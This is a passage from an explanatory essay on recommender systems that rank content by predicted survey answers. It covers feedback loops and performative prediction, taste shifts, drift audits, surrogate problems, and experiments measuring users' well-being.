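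*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulated a system that recommends scientific papers and is repeatedly trained on users' responses to its own recommendations. With each round, the system recommended more papers from the user's own field. A version that used a form of inverse propensity weighting to correct for each paper's chance of being seen didn't narrow in this way.

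### Stable predictors and optimal ones

In the table, the scores stop changing after the first retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a predictor performatively stable: no other predictor would fit better the data that arises while it is in use. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest error of all when each predictor is judged on the data that its own use produces. If θ stands for a predictor's settings and D(θ) for the data that arises when a platform uses it, the definitions are:

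stable: θ* minimizes error(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ

optimal: θ* minimizes error(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

To check whether a predictor is stable, one looks for a better fit to the same data, but to check whether it is optimal, one must account for how the data changes with each predictor considered.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic works for a feed. Suppose 60% of viewers would like gardening videos and 40% would like car videos if the platform made no predictions. When the prediction for one kind of video is high, the platform presents that kind more attractively, and slightly more viewers like it. For every percentage point that the prediction is above or below 50%, the share who actually like it moves a quarter of a point in the same direction.

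The platform first predicts 60% for gardening. The true share rises to 62.5%, so the next predictor gives 62.5%, and the true share rises to 63.1%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the true share both settle at 63.3%, so the predictor is stable and exactly right.

The optimal predictor, meaning only the one with the lowest possible average squared error, by contrast predicts that 70% of viewers will like gardening videos, but only 65% then do. Its prediction for car videos is five points too low. Its error is still lower than the stable predictor's (0.230 compared with 0.232) because it makes opinions more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If people watch equal numbers of both kinds of video, half of the views satisfy them under either predictor.

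A platform that wants people to like what they see therefore has a different goal from both. Retraining can lead the platform to a stable predictor that is accurate about everything in the feed but still leaves the best videos out, as with chess. The stable predictor also looks better than its rivals on data collected while it was in use. On that data, the optimal predictor would have an error of 0.237, so an offline test would reject it.

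A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradicts them. It distinguishes reducing error by learning, which means fitting the data as it is, from reducing it by steering, which means shifting the data towards something easier to predict. Moving from 63.3% to 70% in the example is steering. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why an optimal predictor is usually much harder to find than a stable one. Checking that a predictor is stable requires only the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other predictor would produce.

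Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles quickly on a stable predictor if the measure of error is well behaved and the data responds only weakly to the predictor. Otherwise it may never settle. Suppose people enjoy a joke only while it is rare. When its Ŝ is low, few people see it and they all like it, so the next predictor gives it a high Ŝ. The ranker then shows it everywhere, everyone gets tired of it, and its Ŝ drops again. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever in the same way.

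Under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictors are also close together. In general they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. A ranker may not meet the conditions, because a tiny change in Ŝ can move a video from second place to first and change who sees it.

A predictor can stay accurate because its use does harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best chances of survival. Fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook but respond better to treatment. Suppose that with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. If the hospital stops treating the patients with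 fast-growing tumours and their survival falls to 25%, the predictor separates the two groups better than before.

Something similar could happen with a language course on a video app. The predictor gives the lessons a low Ŝ for a certain viewer, so the ranker shows her only the fourth and the ninth. She can't follow them and says she is dissatisfied, which confirms the prediction, although she would have enjoyed the course if she had started with the first lesson.

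Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a predictor that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it hasn't changed any outcomes. This result doesn't apply to a feed, because a treatment decision helps by changing what happens to a patient, while a ranker can help by choosing better videos even if no viewer's opinion of any video changes.

### When tastes change along with the predictions

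If watching videos changes people's tastes, Ŝ can match S perfectly while both change. Suppose a viewer in January would give slow documentaries four stars and quick clips three. Her feed consists mostly of quick clips, and by June she would give clips four stars and documentaries two. A predictor that tracks her changing answers is right in both months, so there is no drift. The average answer about her feed has risen from three stars to four, but by her January taste the feed is still worth three.

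*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem by simulating users who gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected the system to offer. One recommender chose whatever would engage users most at each step, while another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The researchers then valued the items users chose by three standards: the users' tastes at that moment, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

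| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three when judged by users' current tastes, but its recommendations had negative value by the other two standards. It had moved users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one small region. The penalty, which rewards the recommender for doing well by all three standards, removed most of this effect but reduced the value measured by current tastes by about 30%.

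These figures show that such a shift is possible, but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that some tastes were easier to serve than others, which meant the long-term recommender could do better by changing people's tastes. They note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The values also represent engagement rather than survey answers. A ranker that scores one video at a time by Ŝ is closer to the short-sighted recommender, which shifted tastes less, unless the company chooses its survey terms by their effect on retention.

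All media can change people's tastes. Someone who hears a lot of jazz on the radio may come to love it, and few people would call that a harm. Carroll and colleagues accept that any recommender will influence preferences and that people often change in ways nobody needs to prevent. They don't want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed. But their penalty would count the jazz lover's new taste as a departure from her old one, and a random feed might never have played her enough jazz to change her mind. They therefore treat a large shift as a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

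The objection shows that not every change of taste is bad, but it doesn't make rising survey scores evidence of a better feed, because scores can rise when viewers' tastes change even if the videos don't improve. A platform could test for this by randomly assigning viewers to one of two rankers for six months, then asking both groups about the same 50 videos. Any difference in the answers would be an effect of the rankers on S. The published tests at Meta and Kuaishou compared answers about different feeds, so their results could reflect better videos, changed tastes or both.

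### Measuring drift with fresh answers

A platform needs new survey answers to measure drift, and the result depends on which views it asks about. A random sample of ordinary views reveals errors on videos the ranker already shows. In the example with four kinds of video, this audit would find no error after the first round. To discover that viewers like chess, the platform has to show some videos the ranker would not have chosen.

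For a small percentage of requests for suggested images, Pinterest showed a random sample of all the candidates in random order. To limit the annoyance, it gave each user these unranked results for only a few requests. This produced far less training data than the ordinary logs, but the resulting models performed better. Pinterest also began adding images from new sources to this random traffic for a while before testing them in the ranker, so that the model's training data would include them.

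In the example with four kinds of video, suppose the platform gets 1,000 answers per round, 100 of them from randomly chosen videos. Chess then gets about 25 answers. With a true share of 70%, the average of those answers will exceed comedy's 55% about 95% of the time, so one round is usually enough to put chess into the feed.

Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so traffic set aside for random videos yields fewer of them. At the rates Li and colleagues report for Kuaishou, setting aside 1% of a million views would yield at most one answer. If Kuaishou showed a questionnaire on all 10,000 of those views, it would get up to 200 answers. That is twice as many as it now gets from the whole million, but it would have to show three times as many questionnaires.

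A method called prediction-powered inference combines a small number of fresh answers with the predictions that a platform has for every view:

estimated average S = average Ŝ over all views + average of (S − Ŝ) over the surveyed views

Suppose the average predicted answer, Ŝ, over a million views is 0.62. On 1,000 randomly chosen views, the average answer is 0.55 and the average Ŝ is 0.61, so the predictions are 0.06 too high. The estimated average answer over all million views is therefore 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56. This correction works however wrong the predictions are, as long as the answers come from a random sample. It also measures drift directly. If the correction was −0.01 in January and is −0.06 in June, the predictor has drifted toward overrating what the feed shows.

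The method saves many answers only if the predictor is good. With millions of predictions, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the surveyed views, and for a calibrated predictor it is

sampling variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(S) / n

where n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between Ŝ and S. Without predictions, the variance would be Var(S)/n. At the typical correlation of 0.2 that one platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues, 1 − ρ² is 0.96, so the predictions reduce the variance by only 4%. A thousand answers are then worth about 1,040, and the margin of error in the example shrinks from 3.08 to 3.02 percentage points. To halve the variance, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

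A badly scaled predictor can increase the variance. If its scores vary as much as the answers do, and the correlation is still 0.2, the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what it would be without predictions. The platform can avoid this by multiplying the scores by 0.2 before using them in the formula, which brings the ratio back to 0.96.

Predictions therefore can't replace fresh answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of five percentage points, a platform needs about 750 answers, which would take at least 7.5 million views at Kuaishou's rates. That is easy for the platform as a whole but difficult for each topic in each language, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. An audit using fresh answers also has the same nonresponse problems as the training data.

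An audit can show that a gap has grown without showing whether the ranker caused it. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment called CheckerBoard to test this. On part of the traffic, the system assigns predictions by a fixed pattern instead of using its model, and it reverses the pattern at regular intervals. For example, a video app could give knitting videos high scores and pottery videos low scores for a month, then swap them. If creators upload more of whichever craft has the high score, the predictions are changing the supply of videos.

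In tests on artificial data, CheckerBoard detected strong effects well but needed longer intervals for weak ones. It became less sensitive as more of the traffic went to the ordinary model. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs in some settings, although the statistical test used a threshold of 1%. The method measures only which kinds of item become more common, so it would not detect a change in how people answer about the same videos.

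### Periodic retraining and continuous learning

A platform can retrain its predictor at intervals, such as once a week, or update it continuously as answers arrive, as Kuaishou's EASQ does.

| Cause of drift | Periodic retraining | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|
| New content | Catches up at the next retraining, if there are enough answers | Starts with the first answers, if the ranker shows the content |
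| Changed users | Catches up later | Catches up sooner, but may follow temporary swings |
| Changed question | Mixes old and new answers unless the platform separates them | Mixes them until the new answers dominate |
| Too few answers about demoted videos | Doesn't correct it | Doesn't correct it |
| Tastes that the ranker has changed | Follows them | Follows them sooner |

Answers arrive slowly, which limits how much faster updates help. At Kuaishou's rates, a new format with 100,000 views a day would get fewer than ten answers a day. After a week, the predictor would have fewer than 70 answers on that format to learn from, whether it updates every minute or every Sunday.

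Continuous learning can also overreact to recent answers. If people who answer after midnight like different videos from those who answer at lunchtime, a predictor that gives a lot of weight to the latest answers will start each morning by predicting what the previous night's respondents would like. Weekly retraining averages over such daily cycles, but it would still adjust late to a change that comes with a holiday.

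The feedback loop persists under both schedules. Perdomo and colleagues proved that full retraining and small incremental updates lead to the same stable predictor when the data responds weakly enough to the predictor. In the gardening example, continuous learning would reach 63.3% sooner but would still settle there. It would also still need some random traffic to discover the chess videos.

When the platform changes its survey question, more training can't reveal how the old answers correspond to the new ones. To find out, the platform could show each version to a random half of the surveyed users for a few weeks. If 60% of one half say they are satisfied with cooking videos and 75% of the other half say the videos were worth their time, the difference comes from the question. Without this overlap, the platform could easily mistake a jump from 60% to 75% for an improvement in the feed.

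## Whether better survey answers mean better lives

Audits and retraining can keep the predicted answer, Ŝ, close to the true answer, S, but they don't narrow the gap between S and well-being, W. A platform that ranks by survey answers uses S as a surrogate for W, meaning a quick and convenient measure that stands in for an outcome that is slow or hard to measure.

The surrogate paradox occurs when an intervention raises a surrogate, and people with a higher surrogate are better off, yet the intervention leaves people worse off. Suppose a video app replaces its ranker, and researchers can somehow measure every viewer's W on a scale from 0 to 10.

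| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied viewers | 60% | 70% |
| Average W of satisfied viewers | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Average W of dissatisfied viewers | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Average W of all viewers | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Under both rankers, satisfied viewers are two points better off than dissatisfied ones. The new feed has ten more satisfied viewers in every hundred, but the average falls from 6.2 to 6.0. From the old data, one would expect it to rise to 6.4, but the new feed also keeps everyone up half an hour later, which leaves each person 0.4 points worse off. The survey questions are about the videos, so the answers don't reflect the lost sleep.

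In this example, satisfaction improves people's lives, and the harm comes from lost sleep. But perhaps satisfied viewers are better off only because people whose lives are going well are easier to please. Satisfying ten more people would then not improve their lives, and the lost sleep would bring the average down to 5.8. Satisfied viewers would still be better off on average (6.3 compared with 4.6), so the correlation between S and W wouldn't reveal the problem.

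W can also fall without any lost sleep if the ranker pleases some viewers and disappoints others. Suppose that in every hundred viewers, 20 casual viewers become satisfied and gain half a point each, while ten lonely viewers who relied on the feed for company become dissatisfied and lose three points each. The number of satisfied viewers rises by ten, but average W falls by 0.2.

These are causal Goodhart effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the platform intervenes and the old correlation between S and W doesn't describe the intervention's effect. A stronger correlation would not rule them out. A platform can do that only by running a randomized test that measures W as well as S.

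### Checking survey questions against return visits

Since platforms have no log of W, they often judge a survey question by whether its answers predict retention. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions this way in detail, using answers Meta collected from users in December 2024 and January 2025. They trained models to predict whether a person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The baseline model used 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the person's reactions to the video, facts about the video, and the person's age group and time on the platform. They then added the answer to one survey question and measured the change in AUC.

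| Survey answer added | Number of answers | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more such posts | 63,708 | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the answer about returning made a statistically significant difference, raising the share of correct predictions from 78% to 83%. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

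Unsurprisingly, a question about returning predicts returns better than questions about something else. The result shows that people can forecast their own behaviour to some extent, but not that their forecasts measure what a video is worth to them. The answer may mainly reflect habit rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say "very likely" after almost any clip, and a model given only 28 days of history may not fully account for the habit. Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people about the questions, and seven could consistently tell the one about returning from the other two. That is some evidence that the wording is clear, but eight people are too few to show how millions of users interpret it.

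In a 14-day live test of a ranker that used predicted answers to this question, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. (The paper also gives its results in percentage points, which wouldn't make sense for a session count.) For people who open the app ten times a day, this is about one extra visit per 24 people over the two weeks. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither the next-day predictions nor the two-week test establishes an effect on users' longer-run value.

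### Predicting a return and causing one

Meta says that ranking Facebook Reels by predicted interest match improved retention in every use it tried, but it gives no figures. In the data from Bakhshi and colleagues, an answer about interest match didn't clearly help to predict whether someone would return. Both claims can be true, because ranking by interest match could cause more people to return even if their answers about it don't help to predict who will.

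Suppose each well-matched video raises a viewer's chance of returning tomorrow by 0.01 percentage points. Knowing that one video matched her interests barely helps predict whether she will return. But if a new ranker replaces 40 of the 200 videos she watches in a day with better-matched ones, her chance rises by 0.4 percentage points, which would be a large gain for a platform.

A survey answer can also predict whether viewers return when the videos have no effect on whether they do. Suppose half of an app's viewers are habitual and half are occasional. Of the habitual viewers, 80% say they are likely to return and 90% do. Of the occasional viewers, 20% say they are likely to return and 30% do. Within each group, the return rate is the same whatever people say or watch. Then 78% of the people who say "likely" come back, compared with 42% of the others, but a ranker that got more people to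 say "likely" wouldn't increase the number who return.

Predictive power is therefore a poor basis for choosing which survey question to rank by. A better test would randomly assign users to rankers that differ only in the question they use. Neither of Meta's publications makes this comparison, so it is unclear whether ranking by predicted intent to return brings back more people than ranking by predicted interest match.

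Several other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. The result depended on the wording of the question, the period, and whether the platform measured retention in views or sessions.

### The choice of question

A platform that tries many questions and keeps the one that best predicts retention is already selecting by a proxy. Suppose answers to "Will you come back for more?" correlate at 0.3 with actual returns and 0.1 with W, while answers to "Looking back, are you glad you watched this?" correlate at 0.1 with returns and 0.3 with W. The platform can observe only the correlations with returns, so it keeps the first question. The more wordings it tries, the more likely it is to find one that closely tracks habit.

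The difficulty is greatest with compulsive users. Imagine a man who opens a video app forty times a day and has deleted it twice because he couldn't stop. After a clip, the app asks how likely he is to return for more, and he truthfully answers "very likely", though he would also truthfully say the clip was "barely" worth his time. The predictor predicts his answer about returning correctly, and he comes back the next day, which counts as evidence that the question is valid. A ranker that shows him more such clips gets more sessions out of him, so the live test succeeds too. Asking whether the clip was worth his time looks like a bad question, because he would have answered "barely" and come back anyway.

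One objection is that most people are not like him and generally return to things they value. The data give this some support, since average answers about returning and about worth correlated at 0.63 across users and types of content. But at that level, one answer accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. The correlation with "worth your time" also varied by subject, averaging 0.69 for content about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself projects but 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion. In those entertainment-heavy subjects, a plan to return is a weaker sign that the time was well spent.

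Bakhshi and colleagues did not measure compulsive use, so their results can't show how many users resemble this man. A platform could look for such users by asking a sample of people both questions. It could then withhold the boost from videos that people say they will return for but don't consider worth their time. The platform would probably lose some sessions, so a company that chooses its questions by retention would be unlikely to do this.

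A company may also choose a question to support a decision it has already made. According to a 2020 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Facebook's question about whether a post was good for the world was "meant to support demotion models" that would reduce unwanted experiences. Demoting those posts may have been right, but if a company keeps a question because the answers agree with its existing measure of misinformation, a later fall in misinformation is the result it selected for and is little evidence that viewers' lives improved. Facebook's question also covers effects on other people, so the company could use the answers to justify a demotion that doesn't benefit the viewer.

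Facebook had adopted the question to support demotions, but the answers could still be inconvenient for the company. Another internal analysis found that the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, were less likely than average to be "good for the world" and more likely to be bad for it. A question chosen for one purpose can therefore still produce new information.

### A feed built from stated preferences

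Predictions of survey answers are inaccurate, so most feeds that rank by them don't show what people would get if the ranker knew their real answers. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) simulated a feed ranked by real answers, using 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the personalized feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel, and, if it was political, which side it favoured. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest.

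Twitter's own ranking did little better than the chronological feed at showing people what they said they wanted. Its tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the feed built from people's answers contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility. It also made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious.

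This supports asking people, because the benefit extended beyond the answers used for ranking to how people felt. However, most of the fall in partisanship came from leaving out tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A reader who doesn't hear from her opponents may be calmer but understand them less. Asking her whether she wants more tweets like these can't settle whether that trade-off is good for her.

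The narrowing may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. To do this, a real feed would need a separate measure of hostility in its value function, since the survey answers alone didn't produce the improvement.

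The simulation also involved very mild selection. Choosing ten tweets out of about twenty optimizes the answers much less than choosing ten out of a thousand would, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked half of the twenty. Nobody used the new feed for a week or a month. Participants reported their feelings about one tweet at a time. These reports are closer to W than preferences are, but someone can feel happier after each tweet and still regret spending the evening on the feed.

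### Experiments that measured well-being

When companies have measured general well-being, they have mostly found that changes to their products had no effect on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" feed with a six-month holdback and found no difference in general well-being. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

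Narrower outcomes are easier to change. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers about whether a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. So survey-based ranking can substantially change what people see. The test didn't address whether people were better off for seeing fewer false posts.

The number of answers needed to detect an effect on well-being is easy to calculate. For a standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each arm of the experiment needs

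n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

answers, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of people reply to a survey, as at Google.

| Effect on well-being | Answers needed per arm | Surveys to show per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 | 7.8 million |

By this standard, Facebook's survey was large. It would probably have detected an effect of 0.018 standard deviations if half of the 100,000 people were in the holdback, or 0.03 if only 10,000 were. Unless nonresponse hid a difference, the new feed did not change average well-being by much more than these amounts over the six months.

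In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. They compared five new rankers with the platforms' own. Some favoured posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news from credible sources. The researchers measured well-being with the WHO-5 index, five questions about the past two weeks, such as how often the person felt cheerful or woke up rested.

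The researchers found no effect on well-being. The estimates for the five rankers ranged from −0.016 to +0.013 standard deviations, with standard errors of about 0.028. Each estimate therefore has a margin of error of about 0.055, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 or larger. Pooling the five rankers makes the test more sensitive, but opposite effects from different rankers could cancel out. The extension also worked only on computers, so people's phone feeds stayed the same.

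The experiment did reduce hostility between the parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but it also worsened an index of recent experiences on the platforms by 0.038. The index covers whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. The index combines answers about all three platforms, so experiences on X itself may not have worsened. But a company that judged the new rankers on X by time alone would have considered them an improvement without learning that the index had fallen.

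None of the five rankers used people's survey ratings of posts, so the experiment tests whether a different feed affects well-being, but not whether a feed that gets better survey answers does. Facebook's 2018 test comes closer to testing the latter, because surveys had partly shaped that feed's weights. Satisfaction rose slightly, with no detectable change in well-being.

### Effects that reverse after the test

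An experiment can also end too early. Cunningham and colleagues recount two cases in which a change to content quality had one effect at first and the opposite effect later:

- YouTube demoted videos that it considered trashy or sensational. People watched 0.5% less at the three-week mark, but by three months they were watching more than users in a holdback.
- Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking of a random group of users, including those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen. After two years it was less active than other users.

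A two-week test would have led YouTube to drop a change that worked in the long run and Facebook to adopt one that didn't. This is probably because clickbait attracts clicks immediately, while people take time to learn that a feed disappoints them. For example, if removing the quality terms raised activity by 0.4% immediately, and activity then fell by 0.1 percentage points a month as people lost interest, the net effect would be +0.35% after two weeks, zero after four months and −2% after two years. Stray and colleagues say industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change.

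Companies found these reversals because they record activity every day. Well-being could change just as slowly, and a platform that didn't keep asking about it would miss the change.

Short tests often predict the direction of longer-term effects correctly. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) summarizes a check at Netflix that covered 1,098 versions of the service from 200 experiments. Researchers combined several measures from the first 14 days to predict the effect after 63 days, a method known as a surrogate index. The predictions were consistent with the later results 95% of the time, and 79% of the launches recommended on the basis of them turned out to be justified. However, 63 days is shorter than the three months after which YouTube reported its recovery, and the check did not cover well-being.

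Amudala also tested early activity as a signal in 30 simulated experiments with data from 7,176 users of a short-video app. Early activity led to the correct launch decision in 29 of them. But when Amudala grouped users by how active they were, early activity pointed in the opposite direction from the overall long-term result in 68% of the group comparisons. A measure can therefore be accurate for users as a whole but misleading for many of them, as with the casual and lonely viewers.

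Both figures need some caution. The change was beneficial in 29 of the 30 simulated experiments, so a company that launched it every time would have done equally well. Amudala also compared each group's early result with the long-term result for everyone instead of for that group, so some signals that look wrong may have been right for the group.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdbacks of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. A year would have been long enough to detect YouTube's reversal. Facebook's came at some point between one month and two years, so a one-year holdback might have missed it.

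The outcome a holdback measures matters as much as its length. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users. If a company measured that value by sessions, a year-long holdback would count the man who opens the app forty times a day as a success for the whole year. Long-run retention is probably a better surrogate for W than short-run retention, because people eventually leave feeds that disappoint them, but it fails for people who want to leave and can't.

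### Small effects or insensitive tests

One explanation for the null results is that feeds have little effect on well-being. Work, health and family strongly affect well-being, and ranking experiments change none of them directly. These experiments usually compare two versions of the same app, so people in both groups still spend much of their evening scrolling. Facebook's survey was also large enough to detect quite small average effects.

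The other explanation is that the experiments miss effects that exist. An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a new ranker lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for one user in 50 and affected nobody else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Even Facebook's survey of 100,000 people would probably have missed that. On a platform with a billion users, 20 million people would be considerably worse off.

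People who are doing badly may also be less likely to fill in a questionnaire. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 53% of participants completed at least one later survey. The new rankers didn't change that share, but the people who dropped out could still have reacted differently to the rankers from those who stayed. As with Facebook's 2018 holdbacks, a comparison of users on the same platform misses much of the harm if publishers respond with angrier posts.

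Both explanations are probably partly right. The results are good evidence against large average effects from the changes that companies and researchers tested, at least over several months. They are weak evidence about effects on small groups, and about what would happen if a platform gave survey answers much more weight than it does now. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that platforms have no effect on people's lives.

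The uncertainty also limits what a platform can claim for its survey scores, because tests that can't detect harm from a worse feed can't detect benefits from a better one either. Meta's 5.4% increase in high ratings for Reels shows that people who replied found the videos a better match for their interests, but it isn't known how much, if at all, this improves well-being. A user-level survey about the last session, which one platform suggested at the 2024 workshop, might help because it can pick up regret about a whole evening, and its answers change more readily with the feed than answers about life in general.

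Surveying only the users most likely to be harmed would greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose a ranker lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for a tenth of users and doesn't affect the rest. A survey of users in general would need about 39,000 answers per arm to detect the average effect of 0.02 standard deviations. If the platform could identify that tenth in advance and survey only them, it would need about 400 per arm. Platforms can already identify groups of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content. People who watch for hours after midnight, or who repeatedly delete and reinstall the app, would be sensible groups to survey first.
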